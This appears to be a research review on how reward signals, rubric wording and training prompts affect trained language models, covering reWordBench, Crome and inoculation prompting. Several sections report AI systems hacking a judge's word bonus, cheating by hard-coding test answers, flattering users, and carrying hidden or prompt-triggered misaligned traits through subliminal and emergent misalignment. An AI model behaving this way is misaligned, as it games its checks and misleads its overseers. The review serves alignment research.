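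### How much annotators can report

The main argument for order-invariance is that people may be more reliable at judging which response is better than at judging how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, say that developers have avoided numerical feedback because they expect it to be noisy, poorly calibrated and tiring to give. The measurement argument implies that training should ignore the spacing of annotators' grades if that spacing is meaningless.

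Ranks also reduce the effect of a faulty score. Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the last score is a grader's error. GRPO's advantages are −0.60, −0.58, −0.55 and 1.73, which barely distinguish the first three responses. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (2026) replaces each reward with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank. This gives −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15 for any four distinct scores. But four nearly identical responses then get the same widely spaced advantages, even if noise determined their order.

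*RRC* (2026) objects that reward gaps should be proportional to gaps in quality, because reward gaps determine the relative sizes of the updates. One of its methods sets rewards by comparing the responses in a group with one another, on the grounds that a much better response will win more often. But if a judge compares four responses consistently and without ties, they win 3, 2, 1 and 0 times whatever the gaps in quality, so the win counts only give their ranks.

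Other recent research tries to recover some of the strength of preferences from graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers previously assigned numbers to these labels by hand. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring reward gaps larger by 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the label. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead learn thresholds that divide the possible reward gaps into one interval per label. A logistic curve allows for errors, so if the interval for "better" runs from 1 to 3, a pair with a gap of 2 gets that label 46% of the time. Renumbering the labels has no effect as long as their order stays the same, but the learned rewards still reflect how strongly annotators preferred one response to another.

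Afsharrad and colleagues tested three language models on two datasets and two benchmarks. A version of their method that treats "better" and "worse" symmetrically had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations. In one comparison, this version made 282 errors, against 433 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and the average size of an error fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in error size is hard to interpret, because a model whose rewards are on a smaller scale also makes smaller errors, and the scale here depends partly on a penalty that keeps the thresholds from growing. The method handled slightly shifted labels particularly well. Even when the researchers moved every label by one level, the average benchmark score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels.

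*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) makes weaker assumptions about spacing. People rate a simulated robot's behavior as, say, bad, neutral or good. The algorithm picks one example from each class, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalizes differences between the ranks and the ratings. If the ratings contain no errors, the reward functions that minimize this penalty are exactly those that respect the rated order, so they include the person's true reward function. An earlier method pulled all the examples in a class toward the same value and could exclude the true reward function. With the new method, many other reward functions also minimize the penalty, and they can differ in how much worse "bad" is than "neutral".

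Unlike comparisons, ratings can also show that both responses are bad. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines the two. Its reward model predicts a probability for each possible rating and learns mainly from comparisons, while labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" on some responses tie the ratings to absolute quality.

### Gambles and tradeoffs

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always earns a reward of 1, or a risky one that earns 2 with 90% probability and −20 with 10% probability. The risky action's expected reward is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so the safe one is better. If we replace −20 with 0, the three outcomes keep their order, but the risky action's expected reward rises to 1.8, so it is now better. A method that uses only the order of the outcomes must make the same choice in both cases, so it chooses the worse action in one of them.

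Expected-utility theory shows what information the order of the rewards leaves out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and independent, the person acts as if maximizing the average of some utility function. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. These preferences determine the utility function, except that we can add any constant to it and multiply it by any positive constant. In the example, for the risky action to be exactly as good as the safe one, its chance of earning 2 must be about 95% if the bad outcome is worth −20 and 50% if it is worth 0. The two sets of rewards therefore represent different preferences, and changing one into the other is not an admissible transformation.

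One could reply that people need not maximize expected utility. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives axioms for a rule that ranks actions by a fixed quantile of their possible outcomes, such as the median. This rule needs only the order of the outcomes. Someone who maximizes the median takes the gamble whether the bad outcome is −20 or 0, and someone who maximizes the 5th percentile refuses it in either case. The rule is consistent, but maximizing the median means accepting a 49% chance of any disaster in exchange for a slightly better median result.

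The order is enough if annotators rank the actions themselves and account for the risks, because they would then rank the safe action above the risky one. It is not enough when annotators grade outcomes and training averages over them, as it might for an agent whose command usually works but occasionally deletes a database. Quantilizers have the same limitation. They use only the order of the actions' expected utilities, but calculating those requires the sizes of the outcomes' utilities.

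Even without risk, improving some answers may make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum compare a model that fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that slightly improves the style on two others. The second model wins on two prompts out of three, but if the medical fix is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, the first model is far better. They prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can always find the best available model. The order is enough if one available model is best on every prompt, but they found signs of trade-offs between prompts in practice. In one DPO training run, 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with, although noisy labels could explain some of this.

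Their solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, which took roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. One annotator valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures at 6.34, while a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family" was worth only 0.13. Rewards trained on these amounts predicted amounts for new examples with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on comparisons. This test put comparisons at a disadvantage because they contain no information about the unit of payment. Training on the amounts also improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The annotators didn't actually pay, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

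### A hidden preference that survives ranking

An experiment in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, October 2026) suggests that discarding the spacing between a judge's scores doesn't remove much of the unwanted information in them. Earlier research had found that a model can acquire another model's traits by training on seemingly unrelated text that the other model wrote. Kim and Choi asked whether a trait could also spread when the student trains only on its own text and receives only scores from the judge.

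The students were small Llama and Qwen models, which wrote lists of invented words or of numbers. The judge was a copy of the student that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to love a particular animal. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to that list. The student trained on these scores for 80 steps of GRPO, in groups of eight. A second student started from the same weights but had a judge that loved a different animal. The researchers then used 40 held-out questions to measure how each student's log-odds of naming the first animal instead of the second had changed. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two changes.

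They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student wrote too few valid lists. In 18 of the remaining 46, they found statistically significant transfer toward the judge's animal. The effect was small. Transfer in those 18 averaged 0.035, or a difference of about 7% between the two students' odds, and the animals named in sampled answers rarely changed.

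To find out what transmitted the preference, Kim and Choi changed the rewards in two of the combinations, with eight pairs of students each. In one test, they replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values from −3.5 to 3.5, which kept their order but not their spacing. In another, they gave both students the average of the two judges' scores.

| Reward | Transfer, fine-tuned judge and invented words | Transfer, prompted judge and numbers |
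|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.073 | 0.089 |
| Ranks | 0.060 | 0.095 |
| Average of both judges' scores | −0.034 | 0.004 |

Transfer disappeared when both students had the same reward, but replacing scores with ranks had no detectable effect. Eight pairs are too few to rule out a moderate difference between ranks and scores, but the order alone was enough to transmit the preference. Kim and Choi suggest that GRPO's standardization fails to block the preference because it preserves the spacing between scores, but their test indicates that removing the spacing would not have helped. Ranking may strengthen a faint preference when two lists have almost equal scores, because a tiny difference can move a list up a whole rank.

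### Where the order is enough

Order-invariance is a sensible requirement for choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, provided the scores already account for any risk. It should not be a general requirement for training, because trading one prompt against another, or a likely benefit against a rare disaster, depends on how large the differences in reward are.

Training should, however, be invariant to how the developer numbers ordered labels, as the measurement argument requires. Learned thresholds have this invariance, unlike fixed margins calculated from the label numbers. If severe failures matter, annotators should also report how bad each failure is, through stated payments or choices between gambles, because no treatment of ordered labels can recover differences in severity within the top label.

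## Rewording the responses and the grading instructions

The changes discussed so far alter numbers, and algebra shows which sets of numbers are equivalent. Feedback also contains text, but no formula can determine whether two texts mean the same thing. The measurement argument still applies to the choice of words, as it did to the choice of numbers.

### Where wording enters training

Wording can vary in the text being judged, which consists of the prompt x and the response y. It can also vary in the grader's instructions, such as a judge's rubric or the question that human annotators answer. A judge is invariant to rewording a rubric if it gives every response the same verdict under both versions. The feedback may also be prose, such as a critique that the model learns to act on. In that case, invariance means that rewording the criticism doesn't change the trained model.

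If the reward model's scores depend slightly on wording, the policy can depend on it strongly. Suppose the reference model produces one wording of an answer three times as often as another, but the reward model scores the rarer wording 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the rarer wording's relative odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, so the policy uses it about 49 times as often as the other.

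A model can learn to exploit such preferences during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a response contained particular words. The model learned to use the words, and its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 before training to 27.3, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. The bonus was artificial, and it was large given that the researchers counted a response as successful if the judge's own score exceeded 0.5. Some other bonuses had no such effect. The model never learned to exploit one for phrases of blessing in the instruction-following task, perhaps because it rarely wrote any.

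### Human judgments depend on wording too

Decision theory has long required that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, called this the principle of invariance and argued that people often violate it. In the classic demonstration, a disease will kill 600 people unless the authorities act. Some participants choose between a program under which "200 people will be saved" and one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others choose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths, so that "400 people will die" under the first and the second has a one-third chance that nobody will die.

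*Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, chose the certain option in the first version and 41.0% chose it in the second. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* estimates a standardized effect of about 0.6, which is roughly the difference between 65% and 35% of people choosing an option. One of the studies it cites found an effect of this size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

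Incomplete descriptions can't explain the whole framing effect. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so it may not be equivalent to the description it's paired with. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* spelled out both parts of every outcome, and the frame still multiplied the odds of a choice by 1.84, which would turn an even split into 65% against 35%.

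Something similar happens when people rate text for AI training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words. The same annotator's two ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of 281 cases, but differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

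These differences also have causes other than wording. In a second dataset, when the same annotator rated nearly identical exchanges, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of cases. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The datasets are too different to subtract one figure from the other. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need the same people to rate each wording twice.

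The wording of the annotators' instructions matters as well. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites survey research in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. With only two responses, asking which is better should give the same information as asking which is worse. But *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes research in which people picked the same vacation spot when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would reject, because the positive question drew attention to its attractions and the negative one to its drawbacks. The paper suggests that always asking which response is better may leave reward models less able to distinguish degrees of badness.

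A reward model that predicts such labels perfectly will also predict their dependence on wording, so fitting the labels partly conflicts with ignoring the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues consider one defense of fitting the labels, which is to treat an annotator's preference for A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference and train on it. They accept this when the contexts bring out different legitimate considerations, but not when the answer depends on surface wording. According to *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, people obey invariance when they can easily see that it applies. So an annotator who saw the two reactor requests side by side would probably have rated them alike, and that considered judgment seems a better target than either original rating.

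### reWordBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models stay accurate when the text they score is changed. They started from RewardBench, a benchmark with a better and a worse response for each prompt, and measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the better response in a pair scores higher. They then altered the texts in 28 ways and measured accuracy again.

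Some alterations use templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and response. Others imitate natural variation, including typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program. Some alterations go well beyond rewording, such as encoding the prompt by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, or adding a comment that calls each line of the better program bad.

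The tests covered ten leading reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. Seven gave each response a score, and three were language models that chose between two responses. Accuracy fell substantially for both types and for both large and small models, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original texts lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

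In every RewardBench pair on mathematics, the better response puts its final answer in a box and the worse one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The model had apparently been using the box as a sign of a correct answer.

### Penalizing different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also trained reward models of their own. The standard version learned to predict human scores s by minimizing the squared error. In another version, they had Llama 3 70B paraphrase every response and added a penalty for scoring the two wordings differently:

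(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where ỹ is the paraphrase and α = 10. Suppose the human score is 3, and the model gives the response 3.0 and its paraphrase 2.6. The prediction error is zero, but the penalty is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6. Scoring both at 2.8 would reduce the total to 0.04, so the model accepts some error on the original text in exchange for consistency.

The table shows ranking accuracy in percent and its drop in percentage points. RewardBench's "Chat Hard" subset contains conversations in which the responses differ subtly.

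| Subset | Version | Original texts | Altered texts | Fall, all alterations | Fall, paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | Penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
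| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 15.8 | 5.5 |

On Chat, the penalty reduced the fall in accuracy between original and altered texts by 7.4 points. Of these, 4.3 came from higher accuracy on the altered texts and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. More surprisingly, the improvement extended to alterations unlike any in the training data.

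The penalty did much less to raise accuracy on paraphrases than to reduce the fall from the original accuracy. Subtracting the fall from the original accuracy suggests that on paraphrased Chat pairs, the standard model was right about 88.6% of the time and the penalized model about 89.1%. On Chat Hard the penalized model was worse, at about 60% against the standard model's 64%, and it was also slightly worse on Reasoning. A smaller fall therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model has improved.

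Wu and colleagues compared the penalty with adding the paraphrases to the training data and keeping the original scores. Adding the paraphrases reduced the fall on Chat to 12.2 points and lowered original accuracy by only 0.6 points. On Safety, it protected against paraphrase better than the penalty did. However, the extra copies also change how often each answer appears in the data, which creates problems for some algorithms.

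The penalized reward model also led to better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a fine-tuned language model, then fine-tuned that language model further on each reward model's picks. In both settings, the penalized reward model's results won more often than the standard one's, in up to 59% of comparisons. However, the judge was again Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases for training, so the check was not entirely independent. The researchers also didn't use reinforcement learning, which can push a policy much further toward whatever wording the reward model scores highly.

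### Rewording the rubric

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gave a language model several equivalent versions of an instruction for labeling text. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points, and a version with rearranged clauses differed from the others by 8 to 28 points. A developer who tests a rubric only with synonyms could therefore miss most of its sensitivity to wording.

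Recent judges may be less sensitive to a rubric's form. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to grade reports on the security of made-up cloud systems. With six handwritten checks, the judge passed 95.8% of the correct reports when the checks were a yes-or-no list, 97.9% when they were a paragraph, and 95.8% when it scored each check from 1 to 5. With twelve checks written by another model, the figures were 4.2%, 4.2% and 8.3%. The model-written checks included requirements that weren't in the task, such as advice on fixing each problem. The rubric's content mattered far more than its form. But the researchers varied the layout, not the syntax, so their result doesn't contradict the labeling experiment.

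Layout did matter in one of their tests, which asked whether responses were faithful to their sources. Given ten checks as a list, the judge passed 41% of the responses that human annotators considered faithful. Given the same checks as a paragraph, it passed 75%. A response had to pass every check in the list, whereas the judge weighed the points in the paragraph together and could overlook a borderline failure. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses pass them all. The change of layout also changed the rule for combining the checks, and a judge ought to respond to that.

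Developers can also make scores less dependent on wording by converting the rubric to a standard form. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) translates the rubric once into a fixed scoring specification, then adjusts the distribution of the scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, agreement with human graders stayed fairly stable when the researchers paraphrased the rubric or reversed the order of its criteria. Agreement tended to change more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric.

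A rubric's meaning may change even if its text doesn't. Shan and Shao point out that a criterion such as "factual accuracy" works differently when most responses are correct than when most are wrong, and that a judge that learns during training may come to apply it differently. They suggest periodically scoring a fixed set of responses and checking how well the new scores correlate with the first ones, though nobody has yet validated this measure.

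### Reversing the meaning

A rubric also needs a test in which a change in meaning should change the verdict, because a judge that gives every response a failing grade is invariant to rewording.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran such a test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. They had a language model reverse the meaning of one criterion for each of 1,000 conversations and left the responses unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so for only 16.8% of responses by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those by LLaMA, whereas random verdicts would have reversed about 50% of the time.

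In most of the failures, the judge marked the response as violating both the original criterion and its reversal. These verdicts may sometimes have been correct. If a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and its reversal requires advice not to, a response that doesn't mention doctors violates both. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, but the figures overstate the judge's errors unless each reversal was a strict negation.

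A second test avoids this difficulty. Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and had a language model write one response that met it and one that didn't. The judge, a small model from 2024, got both responses right in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Current judges are probably better, but small ones take less compute, which matters if training requires millions of verdicts.

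A single measure can cover both demands. For each criterion, a developer can write a rewording and a strict negation, then calculate how often the judge both keeps its verdict under the rewording and reverses it under the negation. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 25%.

Reward models need a similar check. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) paired instructions that look alike but require different answers, such as questions about the primary colors in additive and subtractive color models. Given one instruction and the correct answers to both, 7-billion-parameter reward models picked the right answer 53.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. People scored 82.8%. Shen and colleagues raised the reward models' accuracy to 57.3%, partly by training on responses with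 some words replaced by synonyms, so learning to ignore synonyms evidently didn't make the models less sensitive to meaning. Language models trained with the more consistent reward model also gave more useful responses.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that trains for both properties at once. Crome has a language model make a response better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and teaches the reward model to prefer the better version. It also attaches pairs of responses to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking about taxes, so any difference between their scores must come from something irrelevant, such as length or style.

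In one experiment, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 85.2%, and on a reconstruction of reWordBench from 60.0% to 67.9%. Unlike Wu and colleagues' penalty, it also improved average accuracy on the original texts. When each reward model picked the best of 32 responses, a GPT-4 judge preferred Crome's choice in 44.8% of cases and the standard model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Part of the gain could come from the knowledge of the language model that wrote the extra training examples. But versions without any tied pairs were less robust, so teaching invariance also contributed.

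### From a reworded rubric to a different model

Few researchers have reworded a rubric without changing its meaning and then measured the effect on the trained model. Asgari and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Ding and colleagues. Edits that preserved the rubric's criteria and passed the usual validation shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%, and the shift carried over to models aligned with that judge. This is the most direct evidence that rewording instructions can change the result of training, though typical edits may have a smaller effect.

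Other experiments changed the meaning along with the words. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) altered only the question people answered when comparing two examples of behavior. One version steered them toward comparing the total reward in each example, and another toward comparing how far each fell short of the best possible behavior. When the learning algorithm assumed the matching kind of comparison, the resulting policy was near-optimal more often than with a neutral question. Because the questions differ in meaning, training should respond to the change. *C3AI* (2025) also changed the content, fine-tuning one model on 58 written principles and another on a subset of 15.

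No experiment seems to have reworded written critiques and then retrained the model. How much invariance to expect depends on how training uses the critique. If a judge turns it into a score, training is invariant to rewording whenever the judge gives both wordings the same score. If the model learns to reproduce the critique word for word, exact invariance is impossible, because training raises the probability of those words. A developer could still require that the model's revised answers stay the same when the critique is reworded.

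### When no rewording is exact

Annotators' judgments depend partly on tone and clarity, so even a careful paraphrase may deserve a different score. Wu and colleagues accept this, which is why they measure rankings. Quotation marks around a response may make it slightly worse, but if both responses being compared have them, the better one should still rank higher.

This reply works only if the change affects both responses equally. Suppose response A has 3 points for content and 1 for style, while B has 2 for content and 3 for style, so B wins by 5 to 4. If a language model rewrites both in a polished style that earns 3 points, A should now win by 6 to 5. A reward model that reversed its ranking would be right, but reWordBench would count the reversal as an error. Some of the measured fall in accuracy under paraphrase may therefore be legitimate, especially where the original responses differed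 mainly in style.

For training, however, the ranking test can also be too lenient. Consider a reward model that gives these scores:

| | Plain wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 2 |

The correct answer scores higher than the wrong one in both columns, so rewording both responses together doesn't reveal a problem. But the wrong formal answer scores higher than the correct plain one. If all four responses are in one GRPO group, the wrong formal answer gets an advantage of 0.45 and the correct plain one gets −0.45, so training favors the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that some alterations changed the scores drastically while hardly affecting accuracy, and they warn that this could destabilize reinforcement learning.

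A stricter test is to reword only one response in each pair. The scores may change a little, but a rewording should not outweigh a clear difference in content. This allows a reward model to give higher scores for good writing without scoring a well-written mistake above a plainly written correct answer.

### Which rewordings to ignore

A developer should require that rewording a judge's rubric leave the verdicts unchanged, except occasionally for borderline responses. The rubric states a standard, and its author rarely intends the arrangement of its clauses to affect that standard. This requirement makes sense only alongside a second one, that negating a criterion reverse the verdict. If different wordings still give different results, the developer can average the scores over several of them. Averaging five wordings whose effects are independent and equally large would reduce the typical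 error from wording by a little more than half. Shan and Shao similarly suggest optimizing against several formulations at once, because a policy is less likely to find a loophole in all of them, but they present this as an untested idea.

Invariance to rewording the responses should be approximate and depend on the task. A grader of mathematical proofs can ignore tone almost entirely, but a grader of condolence letters has to consider it because tone is part of the letter's content. The same holds for translation. Shan and Shao note that respectfulness depends on honorifics in Japanese and Korean, and they cite evidence that the same judge's verdicts agree only weakly across languages. A judge should give the same verdict on factual accuracy in every language, but a criterion about politeness may need a separate version for each.

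## Training the same responses under a different prompt

In supervised fine-tuning, the feedback is a set of example responses, and training makes each response more probable after its prompt. A developer can keep every response and change only the prompts, replacing each pair (x, y) with (x′, y). The two trained models cannot be identical, since one learns to give y after x and the other learns to give it after x′. They often behave differently on other prompts too, such as those that users will send, and some developers exploit this difference.

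### Asking for the unwanted trait

A model may learn something harmful from its training data along with something useful. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the harmful behavior, keeps the responses the same, and removes the instruction after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced the method in October 2025, in two papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

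In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues rewrote the solutions to grade-school math problems in all-caps Spanish. After training on them, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions in all-caps Spanish too. But when each training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost always answered in English, often still in all caps, although no training response was in English. They repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 75% of its answers were in all-caps English when the test prompt asked for concise answers, compared with 35% when it didn't. Without the Spanish instruction in training, the share was 1–2%.

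Wichers and colleagues trained a different Qwen model on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. When the training prompts asked for code that passes only that test, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs. With two of the four instructions tested, it wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training program cheated. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect for a model trained on sycophantic answers. A judge scored the model's sycophancy from 0 to 100, and the score was 94.1 after training without an inoculation prompt and 5.6 on average after training with one.

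Most instructions that don't match the trait do little to stop a model from learning it. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented the harmful answers, but a placebo with similar wording that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not. Grant and colleagues trained a model to adopt an "evil" persona and found that prompts made of random sentences left 97% of the trait and neutral instructions left 95%. Sycophancy prompts left 66% on average, but the results varied widely, so an instruction for a different trait sometimes works.

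### Why the instruction works

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change. When training raises the probability p of a token, the push on that token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p. If a model would begin a harmful answer 10% of the time without the instruction and 80% of the time with it, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.9 to 0.2. Features of the response that the instruction doesn't make more likely still get the full push.

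If this is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four settings, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained model cheat, yet they still worked as inoculations. They may have made cheating more likely, but not enough for it to appear in the samples.

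Tan and colleagues also used training to give a prompt its meaning. They first trained a model to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers under the Alice prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same German training made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore kept German from spreading to the Bob prompt only if the model had already learned to associate Alice with German.

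O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did something similar on a larger scale. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a context marked by that token. Then, with the token in the system prompt, they trained it to give risky advice. With the token removed, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. The same system prompt gave no protection without the documents. The results did not carry over reliably to a smaller model or a larger one.

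In April 2026, Grant and colleagues examined the mechanism more directly by measuring the loss (the average negative log probability per token) on "evil" training data. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss from 3.70 to 3.36, making a typical token about 1.4 times as probable, whereas neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. These results fit the proposed explanation. But a related method, which adds a vector representing the trait to the model's internal activations during training, also protects the model while raising the loss to 3.97, so protection doesn't always require a lower loss.

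They also tested whether inoculation works by changing the direction of the updates. The prompts almost eliminated the part of the training signal that pushes the model's activations toward "evil". But deleting that part without any prompt only reduced the trait score from 90.0 to 89.6, and deleting it from a run with inoculation prompts didn't weaken the protection. The change of direction therefore can't explain inoculation, and the full mechanism is still unknown.

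### Side effects and attempts to fix them

An inoculated model may still have the trait and express it only under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers under system prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

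In another experiment, their training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona.

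Inoculation can also interfere with what the developer wants the model to learn. When Grant and colleagues put the "evil" training responses in capital letters, a model trained without inoculation learned to write 99% of its text in capitals. A model trained with one of three inoculation prompts, chosen at random for each example, wrote 55% of its text in capitals. A single fixed prompt protected better against "evil" but prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

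In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (September 2026), Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tried to fix both problems. They considered data in which 5% of the examples were clean, showing the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They repeated the clean examples until these made up 25% of training, paired them with varied ordinary prompts, and added the inoculation prompt only to the rest. In all six combinations of model and traits, this reduced the unwanted trait under unrelated prompts, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation did.

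One of their comparisons isolates the effect of the prompts. Two versions used the same examples equally often, but one also put the inoculation prompt on the clean examples. That version had more of the unwanted trait and less of the wanted one. Mislabeling mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait much more common, so the method depends on identifying clean examples correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues found that prompts resembling the rest of the training prompt increased misalignment even without their new token. They had hoped the token would prevent accidental triggering, since no ordinary prompt contains it.

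### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. A control condition kept the same responses but changed the prompts so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment then largely disappeared.

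Dubiński and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1, using about 4,500 of the coding tasks. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions, with and without a note saying the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Training prompts | Original questions | Questions with the class note |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | 57.7% | 64.1% |
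| Insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Tan and colleagues argue that the legitimate request works as an inoculation. The 8.0% supports this, because inoculated models also misbehave under prompts that resemble their training. The remaining misalignment disappeared when GPT-4.1 had written the insecure code itself.

The effect may depend on the model. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment was no lower with the teaching request (4.5–8.0%) than with ordinary tasks (1.8–5.2%). The first training step pushed toward misaligned answers about 7% more strongly for the ordinary tasks, though. With so little misalignment in either condition, a difference in behavior would be hard to detect.

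### Lists of numbers and a love of owls

In the cases so far, the text that changed the result had a relevant meaning, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, can occur without one. Tan and colleagues reproduced it by telling GPT-4.1 to love owls and having it write roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers. They trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists and asked it for its favorite animal in 50 different ways. It named the owl 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. Kim and Choi, whose experiment was described earlier, found a weaker transfer through a judge's scores.

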